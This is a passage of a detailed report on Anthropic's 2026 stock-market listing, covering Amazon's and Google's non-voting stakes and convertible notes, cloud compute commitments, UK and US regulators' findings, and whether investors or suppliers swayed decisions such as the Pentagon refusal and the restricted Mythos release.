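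According to Cape Fear Advisors, the prospectus says Amazon "has elected not to waive" the cap. That wording suggests that Amazon could have waived it, perhaps without Anthropic's consent. If so, Anthropic may not be able to rely on the cap to keep Amazon from owning more of the company than Anthropic wants, as it can with Google's cap.

Amazon had little reason to convert its notes quickly. The rollover notes convert into a fixed number of shares as long as the stock stays above the original conversion price, so Amazon gains as much from a rising share price as it would by owning the shares. It also keeps a creditor's protection while it holds the notes.

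But if Amazon waited until Anthropic repaid the notes in cash, it would get back about $5.2 billion of principal, based on the average conversion price, and give up shares worth $128 billion at the listing price. Anthropic's share count would have to reach about 29 billion for all of Amazon's shares to fit under a 12% cap, so Amazon will probably waive the cap or sell stock to make room.

The cap limits how much Amazon owns at any one time, but Amazon could still convert every note by selling shares as it went. If it sold 500 million shares to unaffiliated buyers, they would become voting Class A stock under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and Amazon could then convert notes into roughly 500 million new shares. Amazon probably cannot start selling at once, because it expected a lock-up, a period after a listing when existing holders may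 not sell.

Waiving the cap could also give Amazon a small power: to block, by itself, any charter amendment that required a separate vote of Class N shareholders. Amazon, Google and the six other companies that bought stock alongside the listing held about 3.9 billion of these non-voting shares, and Amazon had just under half. If Amazon converted all of its notes, it would have about 64%, assuming nobody else held much Class N.

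### How Amazon booked $16.8 billion in one quarter

Amazon reported $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains from Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, although it received no cash. Two accounting rules produced the gains. Amazon revalues its notes every quarter but records the change in a part of stockholders' equity that does not count as profit. It values its preferred stock at the last observable price, such as the price in a new funding round, and records any change in profit.

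The February funding round set a higher price for the preferred stock, which added about $12.3 billion to Amazon's profit. The other $4.5 billion came from converting notes. Those notes had been gaining value for years, but Amazon didn't count the gains as profit until the notes were converted.

On Amazon's balance sheet, the preferred stock rose from $14.8 billion to $32.0 billion during the quarter, an increase of $17.2 billion. Subtracting the $12.3 billion leaves about $4.9 billion of newly converted notes. Since $4.5 billion of that was gain, Amazon originally paid about $0.4 billion for them.

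Amazon's accounts show pre-tax income of $39.8 billion for the quarter, so the $16.8 billion was 42% of the total, less than the "more than half" that Fortune (2026) reported. A large share of Amazon's profit still came from its investment in Anthropic, whose directors it had no part in choosing.

| End of | Preferred stock | Notes | Total | Effect on profit that quarter, before tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
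| December 2025 | $14.8 billion | $45.8 billion | $60.6 billion | |
| March 2026 | $32.0 billion | $42.2 billion | $74.2 billion | $16.8 billion |
| June 2026 | $92.5 billion | $97.9 billion | $190.4 billion | Most of $53.4 billion |
| September 2026 | $92.5 billion | $146.2 billion | $238.7 billion | About $0.04 billion |

In its second-quarter results, Amazon attributed most of $53.4 billion in other income to Anthropic. In the third quarter the notes gained another $48.3 billion, but almost none of this reached Amazon's profit because Anthropic held no funding round that would have changed the price of the preferred stock much. Amazon's net income fell slightly, which the company attributed to the comparison with a year earlier, when it had booked a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Amazon's reported profits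 therefore reflect when Anthropic raised money and when Amazon converted notes more than how fast the investment was growing.

### Why Anthropic recorded a loss on the same notes

Amazon's convertible notes are an asset for Amazon and a debt for Anthropic. Suppose a company borrows $100 through a note that converts into ten shares, and its share price then rises from $10 to $50. The lender can now claim shares worth $500, so the company records a debt of $500 and a loss of $400, which comes entirely from the higher share price and not from any cash it has paid.

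Press reports and commentators give several very different figures for Anthropic's losses in 2026, but the figures cover different periods and measure different things.

| Figure | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $80.7 billion | January to June | Net loss |
| $72.4 billion | January to June | The part of that loss from revaluing notes, derivatives and SAFEs |
| $94.3 billion | January to September | The charge for the rise in the notes' value |
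| $567 million | July to September | Operating loss, which leaves out the revaluation |

The $72.4 billion loss from revaluing the notes is therefore part of the $80.7 billion net loss, and the other $8.3 billion came from everything else. The $94.3 billion figure covers only the notes, over a period three months longer. Mowshowitz attributes the first-half loss to the notes' revaluation, which accounts for about 90% of it, and points out that Anthropic's cash flow in those six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

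On 30 September, Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion and Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Both figures were estimates, since Anthropic's shares did not yet trade on an exchange, and a company's valuation of its own debt also reflects the risk that it won't pay. Cape Fear Advisors could not fully explain the $15.7 billion gap. The listing price implied a higher value than either estimate. The shares behind the rollover notes now have a market price, so each $1 rise in Anthropic's stock should add about $1.5 billion to the company's reported losses.

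Mowshowitz puts "loss" in quotation marks because the notes were in effect already shares. Anthropic did not spend the money, but the charge measures a cost to the other stockholders, whose stake shrinks when Amazon receives shares at $3.37 that Anthropic could have sold at $83. The notes were not necessarily a bad deal for those stockholders, because Anthropic agreed to the prices when it was worth far less and might have failed, and without Amazon's money it might never have become so valuable.

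### Amazon and Google compared

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Money paid | $18 billion by June 2026 | About $34 billion by November 2026 |
| Money still conditional | Up to $15 billion, as Amazon delivers computing capacity | $10 billion, if Anthropic meets revenue targets |
| Main instrument | Convertible notes, then non-voting stock | Mostly non-voting stock, with some notes |
| Ordinary votes | None | None |
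| Board | No director, and no observer mentioned in its quarterly report | No director or observer |
| Ownership cap | 12%, which Amazon can apparently waive | 14.99% |
| Stake after the listing | 14.5%, plus notes for 1.548 billion shares | 13.3% |

Nolan describes Google's position as the simpler one. Google also paid more per share, an average of about $19 for its 1.77 billion shares. If all of Amazon's notes convert, its $18 billion will have bought 3.48 billion shares at an average of about $5 each. Most of the difference comes from timing, because Google made more than half of its investment at 2026 prices.

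Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic were worth more than $300 billion at the listing price, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon's rollover notes add about $128 billion to that.

The lack of votes also made these investments harder for outsiders to follow. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Anthropic's prospectus identifies its principal holders and related parties by their voting securities. Amazon and Google therefore do not appear in the sections where readers would normally look for a company's most important investors. Amazon is left out despite its claim to nearly a quarter of the company, although a fund with 6% of the voting stock would normally be listed.

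## Cloud contracts as a source of influence without votes

Google and Amazon together own more than a quarter of Anthropic but have no ordinary votes. They also rent Anthropic the computers that train and run Claude, and they sell Claude to their own cloud customers. The limits on their shares do not apply to either business. Those limits may also be weaker than they look. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google can waive its ownership cap, just as Amazon can.

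In its prospectus, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", according to EconoTimes. A supplier without votes can only urge Anthropic to do something, but Anthropic may find it very hard to refuse one it cannot replace.

### Sales through the partners' marketplaces

A cloud marketplace lets a cloud company's customers buy other firms' software and pay for it on their existing bill. Amazon offers Claude through Bedrock, Google through Vertex AI and Microsoft through Azure. The cloud company bills the customer, takes a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

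| Period | Marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 11% |
| 2024 | 32% |
| 2025 | 47% |
| First half of 2026 | 48% |
| First nine months of 2026 | 44% |

Marketplaces supplied 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $14.6 billion. Total revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half and $17.0 billion in the third quarter, so the marketplace share must have been about 40% in the third quarter to bring the nine-month average down to 44%. One quarter is too short to show a trend.

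A cloud company could pressure Anthropic by raising its fee, promoting its own models or delaying the listing of a new version of Claude. If Bedrock brought in half of the marketplace revenue, for example, a dispute that ended Claude sales there would have put about $7 billion of the nine months' sales at risk.

Anthropic would probably keep many of those customers, though. According to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic has its own contracts with customers who buy through the marketplaces. It therefore knows who they are and could sell to them directly. Claude is also available on all three of the largest clouds, so if Amazon dropped it, customers who depended on it would have a reason to move some of their business to Google or Microsoft.

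Amazon has a further advantage because it both lends Anthropic money and owes it money under their commercial agreements. When its older convertible notes fall due, Amazon can, according to Zinner, recover the loan by withholding some of what it owes Anthropic, whereas most lenders have to wait for the borrower to pay.

### Computing bills that do not depend on use

Anthropic's first public filing, in October 2026, left its total contractual commitments blank, so readers added up the parts. Mowshowitz put commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, while Forlini (2026) gave a much lower figure in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. A week later the company published a total of $895.4 billion, almost all of it for computing power and infrastructure, according to Rijo.

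About 31% of that is minimum spending with the three big cloud providers, Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Another large supplier is SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX that also develops AI models.

| Supplier | Amount | Until | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
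| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | If Microsoft seriously breaches the contract, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Anthropic owes the three cloud minimums "regardless of actual usage". If it used only $90 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would still owe Amazon the other $20 billion, subject to some adjustments. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity based on Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031, but it does not include this amount in its table of commitments.

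These contracts make it expensive for Anthropic to leave its suppliers, but they also protect Anthropic from those suppliers. If Amazon refused to deliver computing power because it disliked a decision by Anthropic's board, it would presumably be in breach, and Anthropic could then leave without paying the rest of its commitment. A threat to cut off a customer is most credible when the supplier can do it legally.

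From early 2027, either SpaceXAI or Anthropic can end their agreements on 90 days' notice. Anthropic expected to be paying SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was running in December 2026. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on all its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If SpaceXAI gave notice, Anthropic would have three months to replace that capacity, probably at a high price. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss partly on $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments, which it said costs significantly more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts.

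The supplier with the most credible threat may therefore be one whose power does not come from its shares. If SpaceXAI cancelled, it would also lose a customer worth about $37 billion a year, so it would need a strong reason to do so.

The fixed bills put pressure on Anthropic even if no supplier threatens it. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, but Anthropic must keep paying for the computers. In the year after September 2026, it must pay $69.8 billion under its commitments, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. If the board held back a model for six months, the company would lose sales while its bills stayed the same.

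According to Zinner, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, but 55% of its revenue a year later. By Sean's figures, the share was 58% in the third quarter.

### Microsoft, Nvidia and money that returns to the investor

In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic signed its Microsoft cloud contract the same month, promising to spend about nine dollars with Microsoft for every dollar that Microsoft might invest.

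Anthropic has promised to spend about six dollars on Amazon's cloud services for each dollar Amazon had invested by mid-2026, and about nine on Google's for each dollar Google had invested by then. These figures compare investments with sales, not profits, and Amazon's contract lasts until 2036. Still, they suggest that the cloud companies could benefit from the relationship even if their Anthropic shares lost value.

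Nvidia gets its money back less directly, by selling processors to the companies that rent computing power to Anthropic. Rijo estimates that up to $206 billion of Anthropic's capacity deals involve Nvidia's processors.

The US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) calls this pattern *circular spending*. If a cloud company invests $4 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends $3 billion of it on that company's cloud, the investor's net outlay is $1 billion plus the cost of providing the service. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that it could resell the equipment or use it itself if its AI partner failed to pay. Such an investor has less to lose from a dispute than the size of its investment suggests.

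Anthropic has agreed to lease $161.2 billion of equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom, which will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. Rijo found in the published contracts that Anthropic receives no cash for the notes, so it cannot use Broadcom's credit to buy from anyone else. The notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, or 13% if Anthropic draws them during what the contract calls a Breach Period.

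Outsiders cannot see all of these relationships. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted eighteen ties, only four of which were named in both. The prospectus did not name Akamai, a cloud company to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion.

### What Britain's competition regulator decided

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined both partnerships in 2024 to decide whether it could review them as mergers. It can do so only under certain conditions:

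- the two companies have ceased to be distinct
- the target has UK turnover of more than £70 million, or the two companies together account for at least 25% of the UK supply of some product or service
- the CMA acts within four months of the deal or of learning the important facts

(Those were the thresholds it applied in 2024.)

Under UK merger law, two companies can cease to be distinct without one buying the other if one gains *material influence* over the other's policy, which includes its strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve commercial goals. This influence can come from supply contracts and financial dependence as well as votes and board seats. The CMA gives the example of a lender that could threaten to withdraw a loan if the borrower did not pursue a particular policy. It may also consider whether a company would avoid some strategies because it expected them to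 cause conflict with the investor, even if the investor never asked it to.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Date of decision | 27 September 2024 | 19 November 2024 |
| Did it have material influence? | The CMA did not decide | No |
| Was Anthropic's UK turnover above £70 million? | No | No |
| Did the two companies reach 25% of UK supply? | No | The CMA did not decide |

The CMA cleared only Google of having material influence, though news reports often treated both outcomes as clearances. It ended the Amazon case because Anthropic's British business was too small (CMA, *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, 2024). Competition Intelligence (2024) notes that the CMA thought Amazon's rights to consult and advise Anthropic could, in principle, contribute to material influence. Amazon was also Anthropic's main cloud provider, so it probably had more influence than Google.

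Amazon had another right that might have mattered more. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, Anthropic had to tell Amazon first about any possible change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. This right did not let Amazon stop a sale, but it could have discouraged other bidders, who would have known that Amazon could bid more after they had spent months preparing an offer. Investors' special rights often end when a company lists its shares, so Amazon may no longer have this one. The founders' majority of general votes has made a hostile purchase almost impossible anyway.

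The Google case is more informative because the CMA did reach a view on influence. *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (CMA, 2024) describes a side letter, first signed in October 2022, that let Google consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, during its Amazon inquiry. Google therefore had a formal way to make its case despite having no board or observer seat.

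The CMA gave several reasons for finding no material influence:

- Google had no votes or board seats, and Anthropic said that to its knowledge no trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust had worked there.
- Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and their interests might differ from Google's.
- Google's contracts to supply computing power and distribute Claude were not exclusive, and Anthropic also used Amazon for both.
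- Anthropic was still raising money from a range of investors.
- None of the contracts required Google's consent to a course of action.

The law firm Weil considers the lack of exclusivity especially important to the outcome. As well as the contracts, the CMA reviewed many internal documents from both companies and found frequent, mostly technical contact. It found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting its commercial policy. Anthropic told the CMA that it did not base its strategy on the possible effects on its investors' own businesses.

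This is the best evidence that a supplier without votes did not control Anthropic, because the CMA could see documents that outsiders cannot. It is not conclusive, since managers who avoid a fight with a supplier do not always write down why. It is also two years old, and the contracts have since grown. According to public figures that FTC staff collected around the same time, Anthropic's cloud commitments were at least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google. The minimums in late 2026 were about 27 and 40 times as large.

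Anthropic is probably no longer too small for the CMA to investigate. Its UK turnover would have passed £70 million if Britain had supplied only about 0.3% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. After the Google decision, a spokesperson repeated that "Anthropic is an independent company", the East Anglian Daily Times reported. In 2024 the CMA's evidence supported this claim, but only in relation to Google.

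### What the US regulator found in the contracts

The FTC's study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as well as Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. In January 2024 the agency ordered the five companies to answer questions and hand over documents, and its staff published their findings a year later. The staff removed names and other details to protect trade secrets, so when they write that "at least one" partnership contains a certain right, readers usually cannot tell whether Anthropic had agreed to it.

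The rights they found fall into three main groups.

At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the AI developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The CMA's decisions confirm that Amazon and Google both had consultation rights at Anthropic. FTC staff noted that companies differed in how much they used such rights.

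Partnerships with AI developers have given cloud companies valuable information. At least one cloud company could see its partner's customer count and weekly changes in revenue. At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. One cloud company described its partnership as a "crystal ball" that showed what computing equipment AI developers would need several years ahead. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

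An ordinary investor wants this kind of information to judge its investment. A competitor can also use it to decide which products to build and which customers to pursue. A supplier could learn more about the business from contracts like these than an observer would learn at board meetings.

**Exclusivity and parity.** Microsoft was publicly OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, while the CMA found that Anthropic's arrangements with Google were not exclusive. Some contracts instead required parity, meaning that the developer had to treat its partner's cloud no worse than its own service or other clouds. In at least one case, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud.

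A parity clause like that could affect a safety decision. Suppose a developer wanted to test a powerful new model with customers only on its own service for a month, because it could watch closely for misuse there. The clause would require it to offer the model through its partner at the same time, or wait. The partner would have some influence over how the model was released, though it could not force a release. It is not clear that Anthropic ever accepted such a clause.

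FTC staff also worried that developers might find it hard to change suppliers. A developer may have to pay for cloud services it no longer uses, and software written for one kind of chip may need a lot of work before it runs well on another. Lina Khan, who then chaired the agency, said such partnerships could "create lock-in", according to PYMNTS's *FTC Issues Staff Report on AI Partnerships*. The staff described these effects as possibilities to watch and did not decide whether any company had broken the law.

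### Do several suppliers cancel one another's influence?

Anthropic's dependence on its suppliers supports the view that they have a veto in practice. It cannot build frontier models without enormous amounts of computing power, which only a few companies can supply. Each big cloud provider can also put pressure on Anthropic in more than one way. Google, for example, could delay future financing, put less effort into selling Claude and offer worse terms on the next contract, all without breaching the current one. As with the Gulf funds, Anthropic's managers might do what a supplier wants without being asked.

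The opposite view is that Anthropic has too many suppliers for any one of them to control it. Google's minimum is about 14% of the $895.4 billion and Amazon's about 12%. Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and describes them as a "single, fungible pool", meaning it can move work from one kind to another. According to Forlini, it also plans to set up its own data centres, which would make it less dependent on cloud providers, though it would still need chips.

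These percentages understate Google's importance, partly because they exclude the TPU capacity that Anthropic expects to buy from 2028. Some of the leased equipment may also depend on Google's designs, since Broadcom helps Google develop TPUs, and Anthropic would find Google's chips harder to replace than Google's cloud.

Harming Anthropic would also harm its suppliers. Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to Amazon, $110 billion, equals about 19% of Amazon's cloud backlog in September 2026, by Sean's calculation. Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $160 billion at the listing price. A serious threat to Anthropic would put both the spending and the shares at risk. If either Amazon or Google put pressure on Anthropic, the other would also have reason to help, since it would like to win its rival's share of Anthropic's spending.

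Whether the suppliers' influence cancels out depends on what they want. If Google wanted Anthropic to stay out of internet search, or to use fewer of Amazon's chips, Amazon would have no reason to support the demand and might resist it. The CMA's reasoning about investors with different interests works well for such demands.

Having several suppliers helps much less if the board decides to slow down. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom all earn more if Anthropic sells more and trains larger models, so they would all lose money in the short run if the board delayed a model or trained fewer of them. Having five suppliers instead of one would mean disappointing more companies. A supplier might still accept the delay because a disaster would damage its shares and reputation, but none of its rivals would have a commercial interest in defending the board's caution.

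There seems to be no public record of a supplier changing an Anthropic decision. The CMA found no sign of this in Google's case, and the FTC's anonymized findings concern what cloud companies had the right to do more than what they made developers do. The contracts did shape Anthropic's choices, since they committed the company to buying particular suppliers' services for years. But Anthropic wanted the capacity, so these commitments are not evidence that a supplier overruled it.

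The evidence therefore favours the second view for demands that benefit only one supplier. The first view is more accurate about pressure to grow quickly, although that pressure comes mainly from the minimum payments and exists even if a supplier does nothing.

Anthropic could resist this influence for some time. Even with no revenue, its cash reserves and the proceeds of the November share sales would cover the next year's commitments about three and a half times. A board that delayed one profitable model in 2026 would have had no immediate need to ask its suppliers for help. The risk is greater in later years, when the company may have spent that money on capacity it ordered expecting much higher sales.

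## Costly decisions in 2026 as a test of investor pressure

In 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of Defense, kept its most capable model from the general public for about two months, and called for the AI industry to slow down. Each decision put revenue or goodwill at risk, so investors had reason to try to change it. Anthropic also loosened its main safety policy that year, a change investors may have welcomed.

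### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The company would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates of the first clashes, based on a later court opinion.

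| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth tells Amodei to accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI announces its own Pentagon deal |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally finds that Claude is a supply-chain risk |
| 27 August | A federal judge in San Francisco rules the designation illegal under one law |
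| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds it under another |

Amodei announced the refusal himself, saying the company "cannot in good conscience accede" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*).

The contract was worth only about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, but the designation put far more of that revenue at risk. Hegseth said it would require every government contractor to stop using Anthropic's technology in any part of its business. Anthropic disputed that he had this power. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from business customers, many of which might also want to sell to the government.

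### What investors urged

Some investors pressed for a settlement, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), which is based on conversations with seven people. Amodei discussed the dispute with major backers, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and talked to other investors about possible solutions. Other investors called people they knew in the Trump administration.

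These investors told Anthropic that they supported it but wanted it to find a solution with the Pentagon. They were mainly trying to prevent a ban covering all Pentagon contractors. Some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". This complaint is about how Amodei negotiated, so an investor could make it while agreeing with both of Anthropic's limits.

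Other investors disagreed about the limits themselves. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six of Anthropic's investors. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but said that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost the company money, and expected a net gain from the public support it won. These six are a small sample of more than 270 investors, and the largest investors mattered more.

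Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, gave little help. Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Hegseth, according to *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). A trade group that includes Amazon and Nvidia sent a letter expressing concern about the designation, but it did not name Anthropic.

The other investors' public silence is hard to interpret. One told Albergotti that speaking up might make matters worse with the administration. Another said that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing. An investor who kept quiet could therefore have been helping the company, protecting their own relations with the government, or both.

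### Why nobody could make Anthropic sign

Investors had no formal way to reverse the refusal, because preferred stockholders elected only one director.

A veto would not have helped investors either, because it can only block an action, and Anthropic was refusing to take one. To get the Pentagon's terms accepted, investors would have needed enough directors to order Amodei to sign or to replace him with someone who would. Investors who had filled three of five board seats at a startup could have done that before the deadline.

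Large investors could still have punished Anthropic over the Pentagon by refusing to give it more money. But Amazon and Google both invested more in April, and many investors joined the $65 billion round in May at about two and a half times February's valuation.

The dispute therefore did not cut off Anthropic's funding, though investors may not have approved of the refusal. Amazon was buying at a price far below what others were offering, so it had a strong reason to invest whatever Jassy thought of Amodei's diplomacy. Anthropic's annualised revenue had also risen from $14 billion to about $19 billion in the few weeks before the March lobbying, according to Reuters.

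Some investors also thought that giving in would be bad for business. They told Reuters that Amodei could not be seen to give in without alienating a core group of employees and the many consumers who had turned to Claude because of his stance. The refusal may have protected the value of these investors' shares, so the case is weaker evidence of independence than it would be if all investors had wanted Anthropic to sign.

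Anthropic had also attracted investors who were likely to sympathise. Mathews notes that many early backers had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good possible. One investor recalled that at a dinner in 2023, Amodei's body twisted as he talked about the dangers of AI. People who invested after seeing that had less reason to be surprised by the company's decisions in 2026.

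### What the refusal cost

Anthropic kept both limits and sued. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if officials really feared sabotage. Lin found that the government aimed to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" (Huamani, *Judge*, 2026).

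Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. That order was close to what the investors had feared most in March. Anthropic avoided it through the courts, without having to give up either limit.

The victory was incomplete, because four weeks later the appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse still expected the court to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s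 Case Next?*, 2026).

Lin's ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and officials said in June that they had completed about two-thirds of the move away from its technology, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though it was suing over the designation and so had a reason to stress the damage. Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the maximum value of the contract that started the dispute.

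### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it called a "step change" in capabilities. Anthropic considered models of this class too dangerous for general release because they were very good at finding weaknesses in software, so it limited access to vetted partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic made the decision, and the Trust's members reportedly encouraged it. Kahn explains that the trustees' job includes advising its leaders on major decisions, especially those about the risks of AI. Directors appointed by the Trust held a majority of board seats by then, so an investor who wanted Mythos on sale would have needed support from at least one of them.

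Anthropic describes the Trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". With Mythos, the trustees seem to have supported caution that managers were already willing to show, so the decision did not test the Trust as a check. A release that managers wanted and trustees opposed would be a harder test. The trustees' encouragement may still have mattered if managers disagreed among themselves, or if it made them more confident that the board would accept the lost sales.

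The restricted release cost Anthropic some sales, but investors were still offering to buy in at a valuation of more than $800 billion that month. A model too dangerous to sell widely is also evidence that a company can build very capable models, so the restriction may have impressed investors as much as it worried them. Limiting access may also have saved scarce computing power, though that alone would not explain why Anthropic chose the model's users so carefully.

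On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the first model of this class that anyone could use, and gave vetted partners a separate model, Mythos 5. Just over a week earlier, the company had confidentially filed for its stock-market listing. A wider release would have helped it impress prospective shareholders, so the timing fits investor pressure, but it could also reflect other causes, such as better safeguards or fear that a rival would release a similar model first. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos 5 for vetted partners is slight evidence that investors did not force the release.

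The government then intervened more visibly than any investor. Anthropic temporarily withdrew Mythos and Fable in June after a dispute with the Trump administration over cybersecurity, as 杨 reported in *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构*, a Chinese article about Ben Bernanke's appointment to the Trust. Limits on stockholders' votes do not protect Anthropic from government pressure.

### Calling for a slowdown

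Anthropic first raised the idea of a slowdown in June, within days of its confidential filing. It reported that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors. One of its co-founders wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Semafor. On 12 September, Amodei went further in an essay calling for a global slowdown, as Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) recounts. He wanted to give safety measures time to catch up, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

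Employees had been pushing in the same direction. By late July, 1,134 people, 533 of them from Anthropic, had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of leading AI companies, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026). Days before Amodei's essay, an Anthropic employee resigned over the safety of the technology. Amodei may well have written the essay without any of this. But a company that competes for researchers has reason to care what they think, because losing them could hurt it as much as losing an investor.

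Amodei also faced public pressure to sound more optimistic. In August he argued on X with a critic named Baker, whom he grouped with Silicon Valley's libertarians. Fortune (2026) reports that someone, apparently Baker, called on Amodei to present a more positive image of AI. It is unclear whether Baker owned any Anthropic stock. Amodei replied that both sides oversimplified the regulation debate, and he published the essay less than a month later.

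No stockholder had a formal right to approve what Amodei wrote. Investors could have punished him only through the board, which they did not control. He may nevertheless have expected pressure to grow after the listing. Anthropic was already preparing extra votes for its founders, partly to protect them from outside shareholders, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Amodei reportedly owned only about 2% of the company.

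The essay asked Anthropic to give up less than its title might suggest. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that the June proposal depended on rival developers worldwide agreeing to slow down and on some way to enforce the agreement. In Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, Anthropic was willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow down alone. An investor who believed a global agreement was unlikely could assume the essay would cost nothing. One who thought an agreement likely might even have welcomed it if Anthropic was ahead when everyone slowed down.

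Some critics accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", meaning that it makes its products sound valuable by calling them dangerous. If they are right, the slowdown statements may have helped to sell shares. But governments could also cite the statements as a reason to restrict Anthropic's business, which would be an odd risk to take just before a listing if the company cared only about its share price.

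Anthropic's tone changed in the prospectus. Mowshowitz thinks the document played down the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that the company would sound as normal as possible. This may be the clearest sign in 2026 that Anthropic adjusted to what investors wanted to hear, but lawyers write much of any prospectus, and its wording is weak evidence of how a company will act.

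### Loosening the safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets rules for when dangerous capabilities require stronger safeguards. Earlier versions required the company to pause if its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic removed that binding commitment in 2026, before the listing.

Suppose a new model can help people make biological weapons, and Anthropic needs four more months to build adequate safeguards. A binding commitment to pause would require the company to wait even if a competitor were about to overtake it. Without that commitment, its leaders could still choose to wait, but they would have to decide while customers and investors were asking for the model.

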